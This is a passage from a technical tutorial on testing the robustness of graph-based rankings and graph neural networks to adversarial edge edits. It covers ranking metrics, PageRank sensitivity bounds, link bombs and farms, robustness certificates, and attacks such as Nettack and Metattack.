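Here $y_{(r)}$ is the relevance of the item at rank $r$. NDCG@$k$ stops the sums at rank $k$. If each target in the example is the only relevant item for its query, mean NDCG falls from 0.400 to 0.323. Mean NDCG@10 falls from 0.358 to 0.226, because the third target drops out of the top ten and contributes nothing.

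Without a cut-off, NDCG can make serious damage look trivial. Wang and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 for every ranking function as the list grows. With 20,000 items, half of them relevant, a random order has an expected NDCG of about 0.92, and the worst possible order, with every relevant item at the bottom, still gets 0.84. They also show that NDCG still puts two substantially different ranking functions in a consistent order, so the problem is interpreting the size of a drop. NDCG@10 largely avoids this problem.

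When nobody has graded the items, a tester can still compare the lists that users see before and after the attack. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two lists, and let $X_{1:d}$ be the first $d$ items of $X$. The top-$k$ Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items:

$$J_k = \frac{|X_{1:k} \cap Y_{1:k}|}{|X_{1:k} \cup Y_{1:k}|}$$

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the lists at every depth $d$ and gives the top more weight:

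$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|X_{1:d} \cap Y_{1:d}|}{d}$$

RBO is usually computed with $p=0.9$. If the first two items of a long list trade places, $J_{10}$ remains 1 while RBO falls to 0.90. If the tenth item drops to 12th, $J_{10}$ falls to 9/11 = 0.82 but RBO only to 0.993. Which change counts as worse therefore depends on the measure.

*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) used both MRR and RBO to study recommenders that predict a user's next action from earlier ones. The researchers deleted one randomly chosen interaction from the training data, retrained each model with the same random seed and compared every test list with its original. Across the four models, MRR, which here uses the rank of the item the user actually chose next, changed by at most 0.0009, and the share of those items in the top ten changed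 by at most 0.0032. Measured by RBO, however, the lists changed drastically for all users. These models learn from sequences instead of a graph, but the result shows that a stable MRR does not imply stable recommendations. A changed list also isn't necessarily worse, since the models found the chosen items about as well as before.

RBO values are hard to interpret without a baseline. Oh and colleagues put the RBO of two randomly shuffled lists at about 0.5, but with their formula and $p=0.9$, the expected value is $10/n$, or 0.01 for 1,000 items. The expected value is near 0.5 only if every depth has equal weight. An RBO of 0.5 could therefore mean complete disorder or substantial agreement at the top, depending on the weights.

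### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ items, and 1 means that the order is the same. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of items. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta r_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

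with the sum over all items, including those that nobody attacked.

Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are not much use for measuring a targeted attack. If one node in a ranking of $n$ nodes falls from first place to last and the rest keep their order, $\tau = 1-4/n$ and $\rho = 1-6/(n+1)$. On Cora these are 0.9985 and 0.9978, even though the target has fallen as far as possible.

The coefficients can also be low when the results that matter barely differ. Vigna compared a ranking of Wikipedia pages by number of incoming links with a ranking by PageRank. The two top-20 lists are almost identical, but $\tau$ is only 0.75 because the order becomes noisy further down. Among pages with one or two incoming links, $\tau$ is 0.31. Vigna therefore weights each pair so that reversals among high-ranked pages count more.

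The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, randomly deleted and added links in synthetic networks of 2,500 nodes and recomputed three measures of node importance. When they correlated the scores before and after, networks with a few large hubs seemed far more robust than networks with evenly spread links. When they checked how many of the top 250 nodes stayed in the top 250, both kinds were sensitive to the errors. The two results probably differ because a few hubs with very high scores dominate the correlation. Restricting a rank correlation to the top of the list helps, and *On Rich Clubs of Path-Based Centralities in Networks* (2018) did this for the top 50 nodes after randomly deleting 1 to 8 percent of the edges. The top 50 largely kept their order under small deletions only if the most central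 nodes formed a tightly linked group.

The measure also needs a rule for ties, which can be common. In Vigna's Wikipedia graph, 99.95 percent of the pages have the same number of incoming links as another page. Kendall's $\tau_b$ counts a tied pair as zero and adjusts the denominator. Breaking ties at random, or by an item's identification number, creates differences that the attack did not cause. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that RBO can change substantially when the formula handles ties properly.

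### Random flips in a watermarking study

A result from research on graph watermarking shows how much these details matter. In *Fast In-Spectrum Graph Watermarks*, Garcia Bourrée, Kermarrec and colleagues (2025) developed a way to hide proof of ownership in a graph. To test how many edits a graph could take before it stopped being useful, they ranked the 1,000 nodes with the highest degree in three real graphs, flipped edges and compared the rankings before and after with what they call the Spearman metric. They report that the correlation fell dramatically when they flipped only 1 percent of the edges.

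The flips were random, so the result doesn't directly show what an adversary could achieve. The percentage also needs careful reading, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measure the number of flips against the number of existing edges, but a flip can fall on any pair of nodes. Their YouTube graph has 1.1 million nodes and about 2.9 million edges, so 1 percent is roughly 29,000 flips. Only about one pair in 210,000 has an edge, so practically every random flip adds one. If the flips fall evenly, about one node in twenty gains an edge, including about 50 of the top 1,000.

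A change this small should not scramble a ranking of well-connected nodes. Ties could explain the drop in the Belgian road network, where the average node has 2.2 edges and the top 1,000 must share a few degree values. They are a weaker explanation for the YouTube graph and the third graph, a dense network of film actors. The result could also depend on how the test treats nodes that leave the top 1,000. The formula is uncertain too, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a paper on Spearman's footrule, which is a distance that sums absolute rank changes, not a correlation. Until someone repeats the test with these choices stated, it is weak evidence that degree rankings are fragile.

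### Curves over all budgets

Any of these measures gives one number per budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy against budget for GNN classifiers. They run several attacks at each budget and keep the lowest accuracy. If a smaller budget did more damage than a larger one, they use its result for the larger budget too, since an attacker need not use the whole budget. The resulting envelope never rises as the budget grows.

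For demotion, the envelope is the largest $\Delta r$ found with at most $B$ flips. In the earlier example with two neighbors, the envelope is +1 at budgets of one and two, even though deleting both edges causes no demotion. Promotion needs a separate envelope.

With several targets, the result depends on whether the tester chooses the best attack before or after averaging over targets. Suppose attack X demotes two targets by 10 and 0 places, and attack Y demotes them by 0 and 8. Their ARDs are 5 and 4, so choosing the better attack overall gives 5. Choosing the better attack for each target and then averaging gives 9. The right figure is 9 for a targeted attack and 5 for a global one. If the model is retrained after each edit, the maximum also reflects random variation in training, so the tester should retrain with new random seeds before recording the result.

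The area under the envelope summarizes the curve. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues take it over all budgets, since nearly every target fails before the largest one. Attacks on the whole graph have no such natural end, because accuracy keeps falling at budgets that no longer make sense. At some point the operator would do better to throw the graph away. Mujkanovic and colleagues locate that point with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that classifies each node from its features alone. Edge flips cannot affect it, so its accuracy $a$ is a horizontal line. If $c(B)$ is the envelope and $B_0$ the budget at which it meets that line, the useful area is

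$$\int_0^{B_0} \left(c(B)-a\right)\,dB$$

They then rescale the area so that the MLP gets 0 percent and a model with perfect accuracy gets 100 percent. A perfect model stays at 1 up to the largest tested budget $B_{\max}$ and has the area $(1-a)B_{\max}$. Dividing by it gives the relative area under the curve:

$$\text{RAUC} = \frac{1}{(1-a)\,B_{\max}}\int_0^{B_0}\left(c(B)-a\right)\,dB$$

Suppose the MLP has an accuracy of 0.60, and the GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 0.84 on the clean graph to 0.60 at a budget of 10 percent of the edges. The area between them is a triangle of size 0.24 × 10 / 2 = 1.2. If the tests run to 15 percent, a perfect model's area is (1 − 0.60) × 15 = 6, and the RAUC is 20 percent. If they stop at 10 percent, the RAUC is 30 percent for the same curve. Cutting the curve at $B_0$ removes its meaningless part, but the rescaling still depends on the largest budget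 tested, so two RAUC values are comparable only if they share that budget.

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured only class labels. An extension to rankings would replace the MLP with a ranker that uses only each item's text or features, such as one that scores nodes by the cosine similarity between the query and their own features. It would also replace accuracy with a quality measure like NDCG@10, using relevance grades that do not depend on the links. The curve would then stop at the budget where searchers would be better off without the graph. ARD can't replace NDCG@10 here, because a ranker that ignores edges has an ARD of zero at every budget, however poor its results.

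### What to report at minimum

A reader can work out most of the target measures above from the following four items, filled in for the example:

| Item | Five-target example |
|---|---|
| Clean rank of each target | 1, 3, 10, 200, 5,000 |
| Distribution of $\Delta r$, with signs | −10, 0, +1, +2, +400 (median +1) |
| Exits from the top $k$ | 1 of the 3 targets that started in the top 10 |
| Curve over budgets | The two rows above at every budget up to $B_{\max}$, using the strongest attack found at each |

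Clean ranks should be reported with the length of the ranked list and the rule for ties. If there are many targets, quartiles of $\Delta r$ for each interval of starting ranks can replace the individual results. A test meant to show harm to users should also include NDCG@$k$ on the clean and edited graphs, or the top-$k$ overlap if there are no relevance judgments.

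## Testing PageRank and other link-based rankings

PageRank scores solve a linear equation, so a tester can often calculate an edit's effect on them instead of training attacks and comparing results. Under some limits on the attacker, the tester can find the worst possible edit exactly. But these calculations mostly concern scores, and small changes in score can produce large changes in rank.

### Changing one page's links

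The PageRank equation $\mathbf{x} = \alpha\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}$ has the solution $\mathbf{x} = (1-\alpha)\mathbf{M}\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{M} = (\mathbf{I}-\alpha\mathbf{P})^{-1}$. The entry $M_{jk}$ is the expected number of times a surfer who starts at page $k$ visits page $j$ before the next restart.

If the owner of page $i$ changes its outgoing links, only column $i$ of $\mathbf{P}$ changes. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the new column minus the old one, and let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The new matrix is $\mathbf{P} + \boldsymbol{\delta}\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}$. This is a rank-one change, because the added part is a single column times a single row. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change, and here it leads to

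$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \frac{\alpha x_i}{1-\alpha w_i}\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \mathbf{M}\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The fraction $x_i/(1-\alpha w_i)$ is the new score of page $i$. In the first example, page $i$ had a score of 0.06 and two links, and it added a third. With its score held fixed, each destination received 0.017. Now suppose the new destination links only to page $i$ and no other path leads back to either page. Then $w_i$ = 0.85 / 3 = 0.283, and page $i$'s score rises to 0.06 / (1 − 0.85 × 0.283) = 0.079. Each destination receives 0.0224, so the two old ones lose 0.0031 each instead of 0.0085.

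The formula saves work only when the tester compares many edits, since computing $\mathbf{w}$ for one edit takes about as much work as computing PageRank again. The new score of a target $t$ depends only on $w_t$ and $w_i$, which are weighted sums of the entries in rows $t$ and $i$ of $\mathbf{M}$. After solving two linear systems for those rows, the tester can use simple arithmetic to find the target's score under any set of links for page $i$. Finding the target's new rank takes more work because it also requires its rivals' new scores. In an undirected graph, flipping an edge changes the columns of both its endpoints, so the tester applies the formula twice.

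*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of update to attack PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs. PPRGo computes class scores from each node's own features and then averages them, using personalized PageRank values as weights. Changing the target's own links makes a rank-one change to those weights. The computing resources needed for the attack do not grow with the number of nodes, and Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in graphs of up to 111 million nodes. A full adjacency matrix of that size would have about 12 quadrillion entries, and an attack that stores the full matrix already needs around 20 GB for PubMed. For other GNNs, they proposed PR-BCD, which samples candidate edges. These were white-box evasion attacks on class labels, so they show that the calculation works at this scale but not how far a node would move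 in a ranking.

### Stable scores and unstable ranks

The total change in score has a simple upper limit. Subtracting the old PageRank equation from the new one gives

$$\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x} = \alpha\mathbf{P}'(\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}) + \alpha(\mathbf{P}'-\mathbf{P})\mathbf{x}$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{P}'$ cannot increase the sum of absolute values, and the entries of a changed column differ from the old ones by at most 2 in total. If $C$ is the set of pages whose outgoing links changed, then

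$$\sum_j |x'_j - x_j| \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i\in C} x_i \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i\in C} x_i$$

Ng, Zheng and Jordan gave the looser bound on the right in 2001. If the changed pages have a combined score of 0.001 and the restart probability $1-\alpha$ is 0.15, the total change is at most 0.0133. That is about 1.3% of the graph's total score, but 263 times the average score in a graph with 19,717 nodes, the size of PubMed. The tighter bound gives 0.0113, or 223 times the average. Since the scores sum to one, total gains equal total losses, so no single page can gain more than half the total change.

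The bound also limits changes in rank, because two pages cannot trade places if the gap between their scores exceeds the total change. If an attacker rewrites all the links on a single page of average score, any two pages whose scores differ by more than 11.3 times the average keep their order. This protects the order of a few very prominent pages, but not of the many pages with similar scores.

In PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85, a page without incoming links has 0.15 times the average score (ignoring pages without outgoing links). If a page with an average score and four outgoing links adds a fifth link to this page, the new link contributes 0.85 / 5 = 0.17 times the average, raising the destination's score to 0.32 times the average. If 5,000 other pages have no incoming links, the destination now ranks above all of them.

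HITS, another link-based method, produces less stable scores than PageRank. It gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The algorithm repeats these two calculations, rescaling the scores each time, until they settle. Suppose ten pages link only to page $a$ and nine others link only to page $b$. Each round multiplies $a$'s authority by ten and $b$'s by nine, so after rescaling, $b$'s share shrinks to zero. If two more pages link to $b$, its factor becomes eleven, and $a$'s share shrinks to zero. Under PageRank, the same two links raise $b$ from 91 percent of $a$'s score to 109 percent. The links therefore reverse the order of $a$ and $b$ under both methods, even though PageRank's scores change less.

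In *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020) measured changes in rank on a network of political blogs. They looked for the blog whose removal would change the HITS ranking most without lowering any of the top five. It was liberaloasis.com, a liberal blog, and removing it reduced the share of liberal blogs in the top 100 from 82 to 77 percent. Nearly two thirds of the affected blogs rose, most of them conservative. An operator who monitored only the top five would have seen no demotion. Removing a blog is a large edit, though, because it deletes all the blog's links at once.

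### Link bombs

In a link bomb, several page owners try to promote a page they don't control. Pranksters once used one to make the US president's official biography the top Google result for "miserable failure". Some link bombs have succeeded with as few as 25 links.

Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, asked how attackers should arrange their links. Attackers might benefit from first linking to each other, because a page with a higher score passes on more. The paper compares four arrangements of $K$ attackers and a target, with no other pages. In all four, every attacker links to the target, which has no outgoing links. The table uses the paper's formulas at $\alpha = 0.85$ to give the target's score as a multiple of its score without any links.

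| Links among the attackers | Formula | $K=10$ | $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1+\alpha K$ | 9.5 | 86 |
| All others link to one attacker | $1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(K(1+\alpha)+1-\alpha\right)$ | 8.9 | 79.7 |
| A cycle | $1+\frac{\alpha K}{2-\alpha}$ | 8.4 | 74.9 |
| Every attacker links to every other | $1+\frac{\alpha K}{K(1-\alpha)+\alpha}$ | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Links among the attackers raise their own scores but divert more score from the target than they return to it. If each of $K$ attackers links to all the others and to the target, it passes the target only $1/K$ of the score it gives out, so adding attackers barely raises the target's score.

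Adalı and colleagues then proved that the first arrangement is the best in any graph, both for the target's score and for its rank. Rank needed a separate argument because the attack that raises the target's score most might also raise a rival's. When an attacker links only to the target, any score that reaches a rival from that attacker must first pass through the target. The proof shows that a rival that stays ahead of the target under this arrangement would also stay ahead under every other.

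The theorem does not limit the number of edits. A page with nine existing links needs ten edits to link only to the target, nine deletions and one addition. If ten such pages with equal scores each add one link instead, the target receives a tenth of what each page passes on, which is roughly the same total. When the number of edits is limited, the choice of attacking pages therefore matters as much as the arrangement of their links. Pages with high scores and few existing links are the most useful to an attacker.

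Adalı and colleagues also simulated attacks by ten random pages on graphs of 1,000 nodes to see how the graph affects the outcome. The attacks had less effect in denser graphs and against targets that already had high scores, and more effect when the attackers had high scores. The target usually reached the top of the ranking in graphs with evenly spread random links, but usually did not in graphs with a few large hubs, which resemble the web more closely. On some of these graphs, coordinated patterns worked almost as well as the best attack, so a spammer could use them to disguise an attack.

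Attackers can also hide by not linking directly to the target. If every path from an attacker to the target must have at least $\ell$ links, one optimal attack is for all attackers to link to the same page, $\ell-1$ links away from the target. With $\ell=2$ and an intermediate page that has five outgoing links, the target receives about 0.85 / 5 = 17 percent of what direct links would bring, apart from any score that flows back in a cycle. Finding the best intermediate page requires knowing the whole graph, which outsiders may not.

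All of this assumes the search engine computes PageRank on the full graph. If it computes scores only among the pages that match a query, links to other pages can bring useful pages into that smaller graph, and direct links are not always best.

### Link farms and the price of a page

In a link farm, the spammer also controls the target. Adalı and colleagues' results then imply that the other pages should link only to the target and that the target should link to a page that sends as much score as possible back. If that page belongs to the farm and links only to the target, the target's score is

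$$x_t = \frac{1-\alpha}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha K}{1-\alpha^2}$$

The return link multiplies the score by $1/(1-\alpha^2)$, or 3.6 at $\alpha=0.85$. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina independently studied link farms and calculated the gains from different arrangements. According to Adalı and colleagues, their proof of the best structure does not cover rank and assumes constant leakage, meaning that the score passing between the farm and the rest of the web stays the same.

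Under the formula, such an attack needs only a hundred new pages to give the target 0.15 × 86 / 0.2775 = 46 times the average score, without changing any existing page's links. An edge budget ignores new pages, so it would count this attack as zero changes.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) counts the cost of taking over existing pages. A spammer can create any number of pages for free (a Sybil attack, which uses many fake identities) and change the links on any page they own. Taking over an existing page requires money or effort, which the model represents as a price, and a few trusted pages cannot be taken over. The prices of all untrusted pages sum to one. A ranking method is $\sigma$-spam resistant if the operator can set these prices so that a spammer always pays at least $\sigma$ times the share of the total score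 that their pages receive.

Ordinary PageRank has no resistance in this sense, and neither does any other method that ignores which pages are trusted. If a graph consists of two identical, unconnected copies of the web, such a method gives at least one copy half the total score or more, and the spammer might have built that copy for free.

Personalized PageRank does better if every restart leads to a trusted page, because new pages then get no score unless an existing page links to them. If the spammer takes over a page with score $x$ and keeps the surfer among the spammer's pages until the next restart, each visit lasts $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps on average. The spammer's share is therefore at most about $x/(1-\alpha)$. For a page with a score of 0.001 and a restart probability of 0.15, that is 0.0067, a gain of 0.0057 over the original score. The tighter stability bound limits the total change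 in scores to 0.0113. Since every gain is matched by an equal loss elsewhere, gains can make up only half of that total, so no attack on that page could gain more than 0.0057.

Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that the resistance is at least the restart probability, here 0.15. So to hold 20 percent of the total score, a spammer would have to pay at least 3 percent of the price of all untrusted pages. This assumes that the operator can make the valuable pages expensive, for instance by having people watch them closely.

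Restarting at one page also distorts the ranking, since that page always receives at least 15 percent of the score. Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this distortion by computing personalized PageRank from each of $k$ trusted pages, giving each page the lowest of its $k$ scores, and rescaling the results. This reduces spam resistance by a factor of up to about $3k$. These guarantees apply to shares of the total score, not ranks.

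### Finding influential edges with derivatives

Suppose that the tester has no particular target and wants to know which edges the ranking depends on most. Kang, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *AURORA*, answer this with derivatives. Their usual measure is the sum of squared scores, $f = \sum_j x_j^2$. In the notation used here, the derivative of $f$ with respect to the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$ is

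$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial P_{ji}} = 2\alpha\, x_i\, y_j, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{M}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

$x_i$ measures how often the surfer visits page $i$, and $y_j$ is the expected total score of the pages that a surfer starting at $j$ visits before the next restart. These two vectors give the derivatives for all edges, and computing each vector takes about as long as computing PageRank. AURORA deletes the edge with the largest derivative, recomputes both vectors and repeats until it has deleted as many edges as the budget allows. The running time is proportional to the number of edges times the budget.

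Kang and colleagues deleted up to ten edges from several real networks. Deleting the edges AURORA chose changed $f$ more than deleting edges chosen at random or by heuristics based on degree, PageRank or HITS. On three small networks, AURORA came very close to the best result found by trying every combination. They also claim that AURORA always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result, but that guarantee applies to the sum of the derivatives, not the actual change in $f$.

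The derivative measures the effect of changing one link's weight while the others stay fixed. But in standard PageRank, deleting one of page $i$'s $d$ links increases the weights of the others. To a first approximation, this changes $f$ by $2\alpha x_i(\bar{y}-y_j)/d$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$ over the remaining destinations. Deleting a link with a large derivative can therefore have little effect on $f$ if $y_j$ is close to $\bar{y}$.

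A more serious flaw of the measure $f$ for tests of rankings is that it stays the same if an edit makes the first and second pages trade scores. Xie and colleagues avoid this by comparing rank positions, but they must rerun the ranking for every node they remove. For a targeted attack, differentiating the target's own score is simpler. This replaces $2y_j$ with $M_{tj}$, the expected number of visits to the target from $j$, which also appears in the rank-one formula. The tester can use the derivatives to pick promising edits and then calculate their exact effect on the target's rank.

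### Certifying the worst case

To use the certificate of Bojchevski and Günnemann, the tester first divides the possible links into fixed links and fragile links, which the attacker can add or remove. For example, to model attackers who own certain pages, the tester makes all links from those pages fragile. Each page $i$ has a local budget $b_i$, the maximum number of its outgoing links that the attacker may change.

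The tester then assigns each page a reward $r_j$, positive or negative, which the surfer collects on every visit. The attacker wants to maximize the average reward. If the reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the maximum average is the highest score the target could reach. To test a classifier, the tester sets the reward at each page to its score for the wrong class minus its score for the correct one, so a high average means a low margin.

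When only local budgets apply, a method called policy iteration finds the exact optimum. It starts with any permitted set of flips and repeats three steps:

1. It computes the value $y_j$ of every page, which is the total reward that a surfer starting there expects to collect before the next restart.
2. It compares each fragile link's destination with the average value of the page's current destinations. Adding a link helps if its destination is above that average, and deleting one helps if its destination is below it.
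3. At each page, it picks up to $b_i$ flips with the largest positive differences and applies them to the original graph.

The method stops when the flips no longer change. Suppose a page links to two pages with values 2 and 4, and could also link to a page with value 5. The attacker can make one flip. For simplicity, these values stay fixed.

| Round | Current flip | Average value of destinations | Advantage of adding the 5 | Advantage of deleting the 2 | Next flip |
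|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Add |
| 2 | Add | 3.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 | Delete |
| 3 | Delete | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Delete |

The method makes a wrong first choice but corrects it in the second round. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's tests, it needed only a few rounds and a few seconds, even with 10,000 fragile links. Certificates from randomized smoothing, by contrast, usually hold only with a stated probability.

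The best edge flips do not depend on where the surfer restarts, so a classifier with seven classes needs at most 49 runs, one for each pair of classes, to cover every node in the graph. In a ranking, one run with a reward of 1 at a rival and −1 at the target would cover ordinary PageRank and every personalized version. At a few seconds per run, checking one target against all its rivals in a graph the size of PubMed would take roughly a day.

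A global budget makes the problem hard because it includes the link building problem, which is to choose the $k$ pages whose new links to a given page would raise its PageRank most. Link bombs are easier because the attackers are given and each attacker's best choice is the same whatever the others do. With a global budget, the attacker must choose among pages whose contributions depend on one another. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm can guarantee a result within any chosen percentage of the optimum in reasonable time.

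They therefore compute a bound. They add an auxiliary node with an on-off choice for each fragile link, and write the problem as a linear program with extra constraints that count the flips. These constraints make the program hard to solve, so they relax it by counting a flip at page $i$ as $x_i/\bar{x}_i$ instead of 1, where $x_i$ is the program's variable for the page's score and $\bar{x}_i$ is an upper limit on it. If the limit is twice the actual value, two flips count as one. The relaxed attacker is thus at least as strong as the real one, so a node that withstands the relaxed attacker is safe. They compute the limits by policy iteration, with one run per node.

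Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the certificates on class labels in citation graphs. They set the local budget, the number of edges an attacker may flip at a node, to $b_i = \max(d_i - 11 + s,\, 0)$, where $d_i$ is the node's degree and $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s=10$, the budget is one less than the node's degree. At $s=6$, nodes with five edges or fewer have no budget. This includes most nodes in CiteSeer, which has 4,715 edges for 3,312 nodes. A high certified share at a low $s$ therefore shows robustness only to an attacker who is limited to editing the best-connected nodes.

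Many more nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only delete links than when it could also add them. Adding a global budget to the local ones increased the certified share further. Training the model to maximize its worst-case margin raised the share by around 13 percent at $s=10$, the strength used in training.

Lowering $\alpha$ also made many more nodes certifiably robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5 percent. The stability bound may explain this, because its factor $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ falls from 11.3 at $\alpha=0.85$ to 2 at $\alpha=0.5$. For a ranking, the operator would still have to check whether the results remain useful, because a lower $\alpha$ also reduces the influence of genuine links.

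## Finding harmful edges in graph neural networks

PageRank's equation lets a tester calculate the effect of an edit directly. A GNN has no such shortcut, because it applies nonlinear functions between its layers, so the tester has to search for harmful edits. For a trained model $f_\theta$, the problem is

$$\max_{S:\,|S|\le B}\ \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(A\oplus S,\,X)\right)$$

Here $S$ is a set of node pairs, $A\oplus S$ is the graph after the attacker flips those pairs, and a higher loss $\mathcal{L}$ is better for the attacker. Cora has 3,665,278 node pairs, which form about $5.5\times10^{30}$ sets of five, so every practical attack approximates the best set instead of checking them all. All the measured results in this section are for class labels, not ranks.

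### Greedy brute force

The simplest approximation tries every permitted flip on its own, keeps the best one and repeats until it has used the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues included such an attack in their tests of defenses. The attack needs only the model's output scores, so a black-box attacker with enough queries could run it. With a budget of five flips on Cora, it takes 13,525 runs of the model if every flip must involve the target node, and about 18 million if any pair of nodes may change.

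This search finds the best permitted flip when the budget is one, but it can miss the best set of flips when the budget is larger, because two flips may have a greater combined effect than their separate effects suggest. Suppose the target has the feature vector (0, 3) and three neighbors, $a$ = (2, 0) and $b$ = $c$ = (3, 1). As in the first example, the embedding is the plain mean of the four vectors, and the score is its cosine similarity to the query (1, 0). The attacker may delete two edges and wants the lowest score.

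| Neighbors cut off | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.848 |
| $a$ | −0.060 | −0.080 | 0.768 |
| $b$ | −0.042 | −0.067 | 0.781 |
| $a$ and $b$ | −0.101 | −0.248 | 0.600 |
| $b$ and $c$ | −0.083 | −0.293 | 0.555 |

The greedy search cuts off $a$ first because that is the best single deletion. It can then lower the target's score to 0.600 but not to 0.555. If a rival scores 0.58, the greedy search fails to demote the target even though a successful attack exists.

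### FGA and the gradient

The second column of the table comes from a cheaper method. A GNN can process an edge with a weight between 0 and 1, so the tester can differentiate the loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. If $g_{uv}$ is the derivative for the pair $u$, $v$, the predicted gain from flipping it is

$$(1-2A_{uv})\,g_{uv}$$

The factor in parentheses is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. The fast gradient attack (FGA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, flips pairs with large predicted gains. A one-step version flips the top $B$ pairs at once, while the iterative version flips one pair and recalculates the gradient before choosing the next.

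One backward pass through the model computes a gradient score for every pair of nodes, which replaces millions of separate runs. The attacker must have white-box access or train a surrogate model. The full gradient has as many entries as the adjacency matrix, so memory runs out on large graphs.

A derivative describes a tiny change in an edge's weight, but a flip changes the weight from 0 to 1 or back. In the table, the gradient underestimates every change and ranks the pair $a$, $b$ above the better pair $b$, $c$. Worse errors occur in trained models. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for flips that moved the loss opposite to the direction the gradient predicted, and for pairs of flips whose joint effect had the opposite sign to their separate effects. They found several cases for each node in Cora-ML.

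### Nettack's linear surrogate

Nettack avoids the gradient by simplifying the model. It trains a two-layer GCN without the ReLU between the layers, so the class scores become

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

$XW$ does not depend on the edges, so Nettack computes it once. A flip changes the target's scores only through the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$, which Nettack can update without multiplying the matrices again. Nettack can therefore calculate the exact effect of each candidate flip on the surrogate's margin. It applies the best one and repeats.

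This gray-box attack needs some of the labels and handles one target at a time. Its weaknesses are that the best flips against the surrogate may not be the best against the tested model, and that the search is still greedy.

To measure how much a linear surrogate can weaken an attack, Geisler and colleagues compared their own attack, which uses the tested model's gradients, with SGA, which selects edits using a linear model of the same kind as Nettack's. On arXiv, a citation graph of 169,300 papers, the number of edges each attack could change was limited to a quarter of the target's degree. When the tested model was itself linear, SGA changed the predictions for 83 percent of targets and the direct attack for 91 percent. Against a GCN, the rates were 58 and 92 percent. SGA also restricts its edits to a subgraph, but that restriction applied in both tests, so the mismatch between surrogate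 and tested model probably explains most of the larger gap against the GCN.

### Metattack and training

FGA and Nettack hold the weights fixed while they choose edits, but in a poisoning attack each flip also changes the weights. Metattack therefore differentiates through the training itself. If training consisted of a single step with learning rate $\eta$, the weights would be

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, A)$$

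and the derivative of the attacker's loss would have two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_1}\,\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial A}$$

Metattack's gradient has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient that FGA uses, and the second measures how changing an edge alters what the model learns. Because training has many steps, Metattack applies the chain rule backward through all of them. It then adds or removes the edge with the largest predicted gain, retrains the model and repeats.

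Metattack is usually a gray-box attack, which trains a surrogate model and uses its predictions where the attacker lacks labels. It takes a lot of compute and memory. With 100 training steps per flip, an attack that makes 263 flips on Cora simulates 26,300 steps, and a standard implementation keeps every step of a run in memory until it has calculated the gradient. The edits are also fitted to one simulated training run, so they may do less harm when the operator uses another architecture or random seed.

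Poisoning a model takes less compute if the attacker finds edits against fixed weights and then retrains the model on the edited graph. Geisler and colleagues tested this with their direct attack, using the same budget of a quarter of each target's degree. Retraining raised the attack's success rate against a GCN from 42 to 53 percent on CiteSeer but lowered it from 92 to 82 percent on arXiv. Retraining therefore does not reliably undo an attack and can make it more effective.

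### PGD and PR-BCD

Greedy attacks never take back a flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues adapted to graphs in 2019, instead gives every pair a probability $p_{uv}$ of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together. Each step has the form

$$\mathbf{p} \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\mathbf{p} + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{p}}\mathcal{L} - c\right)$$

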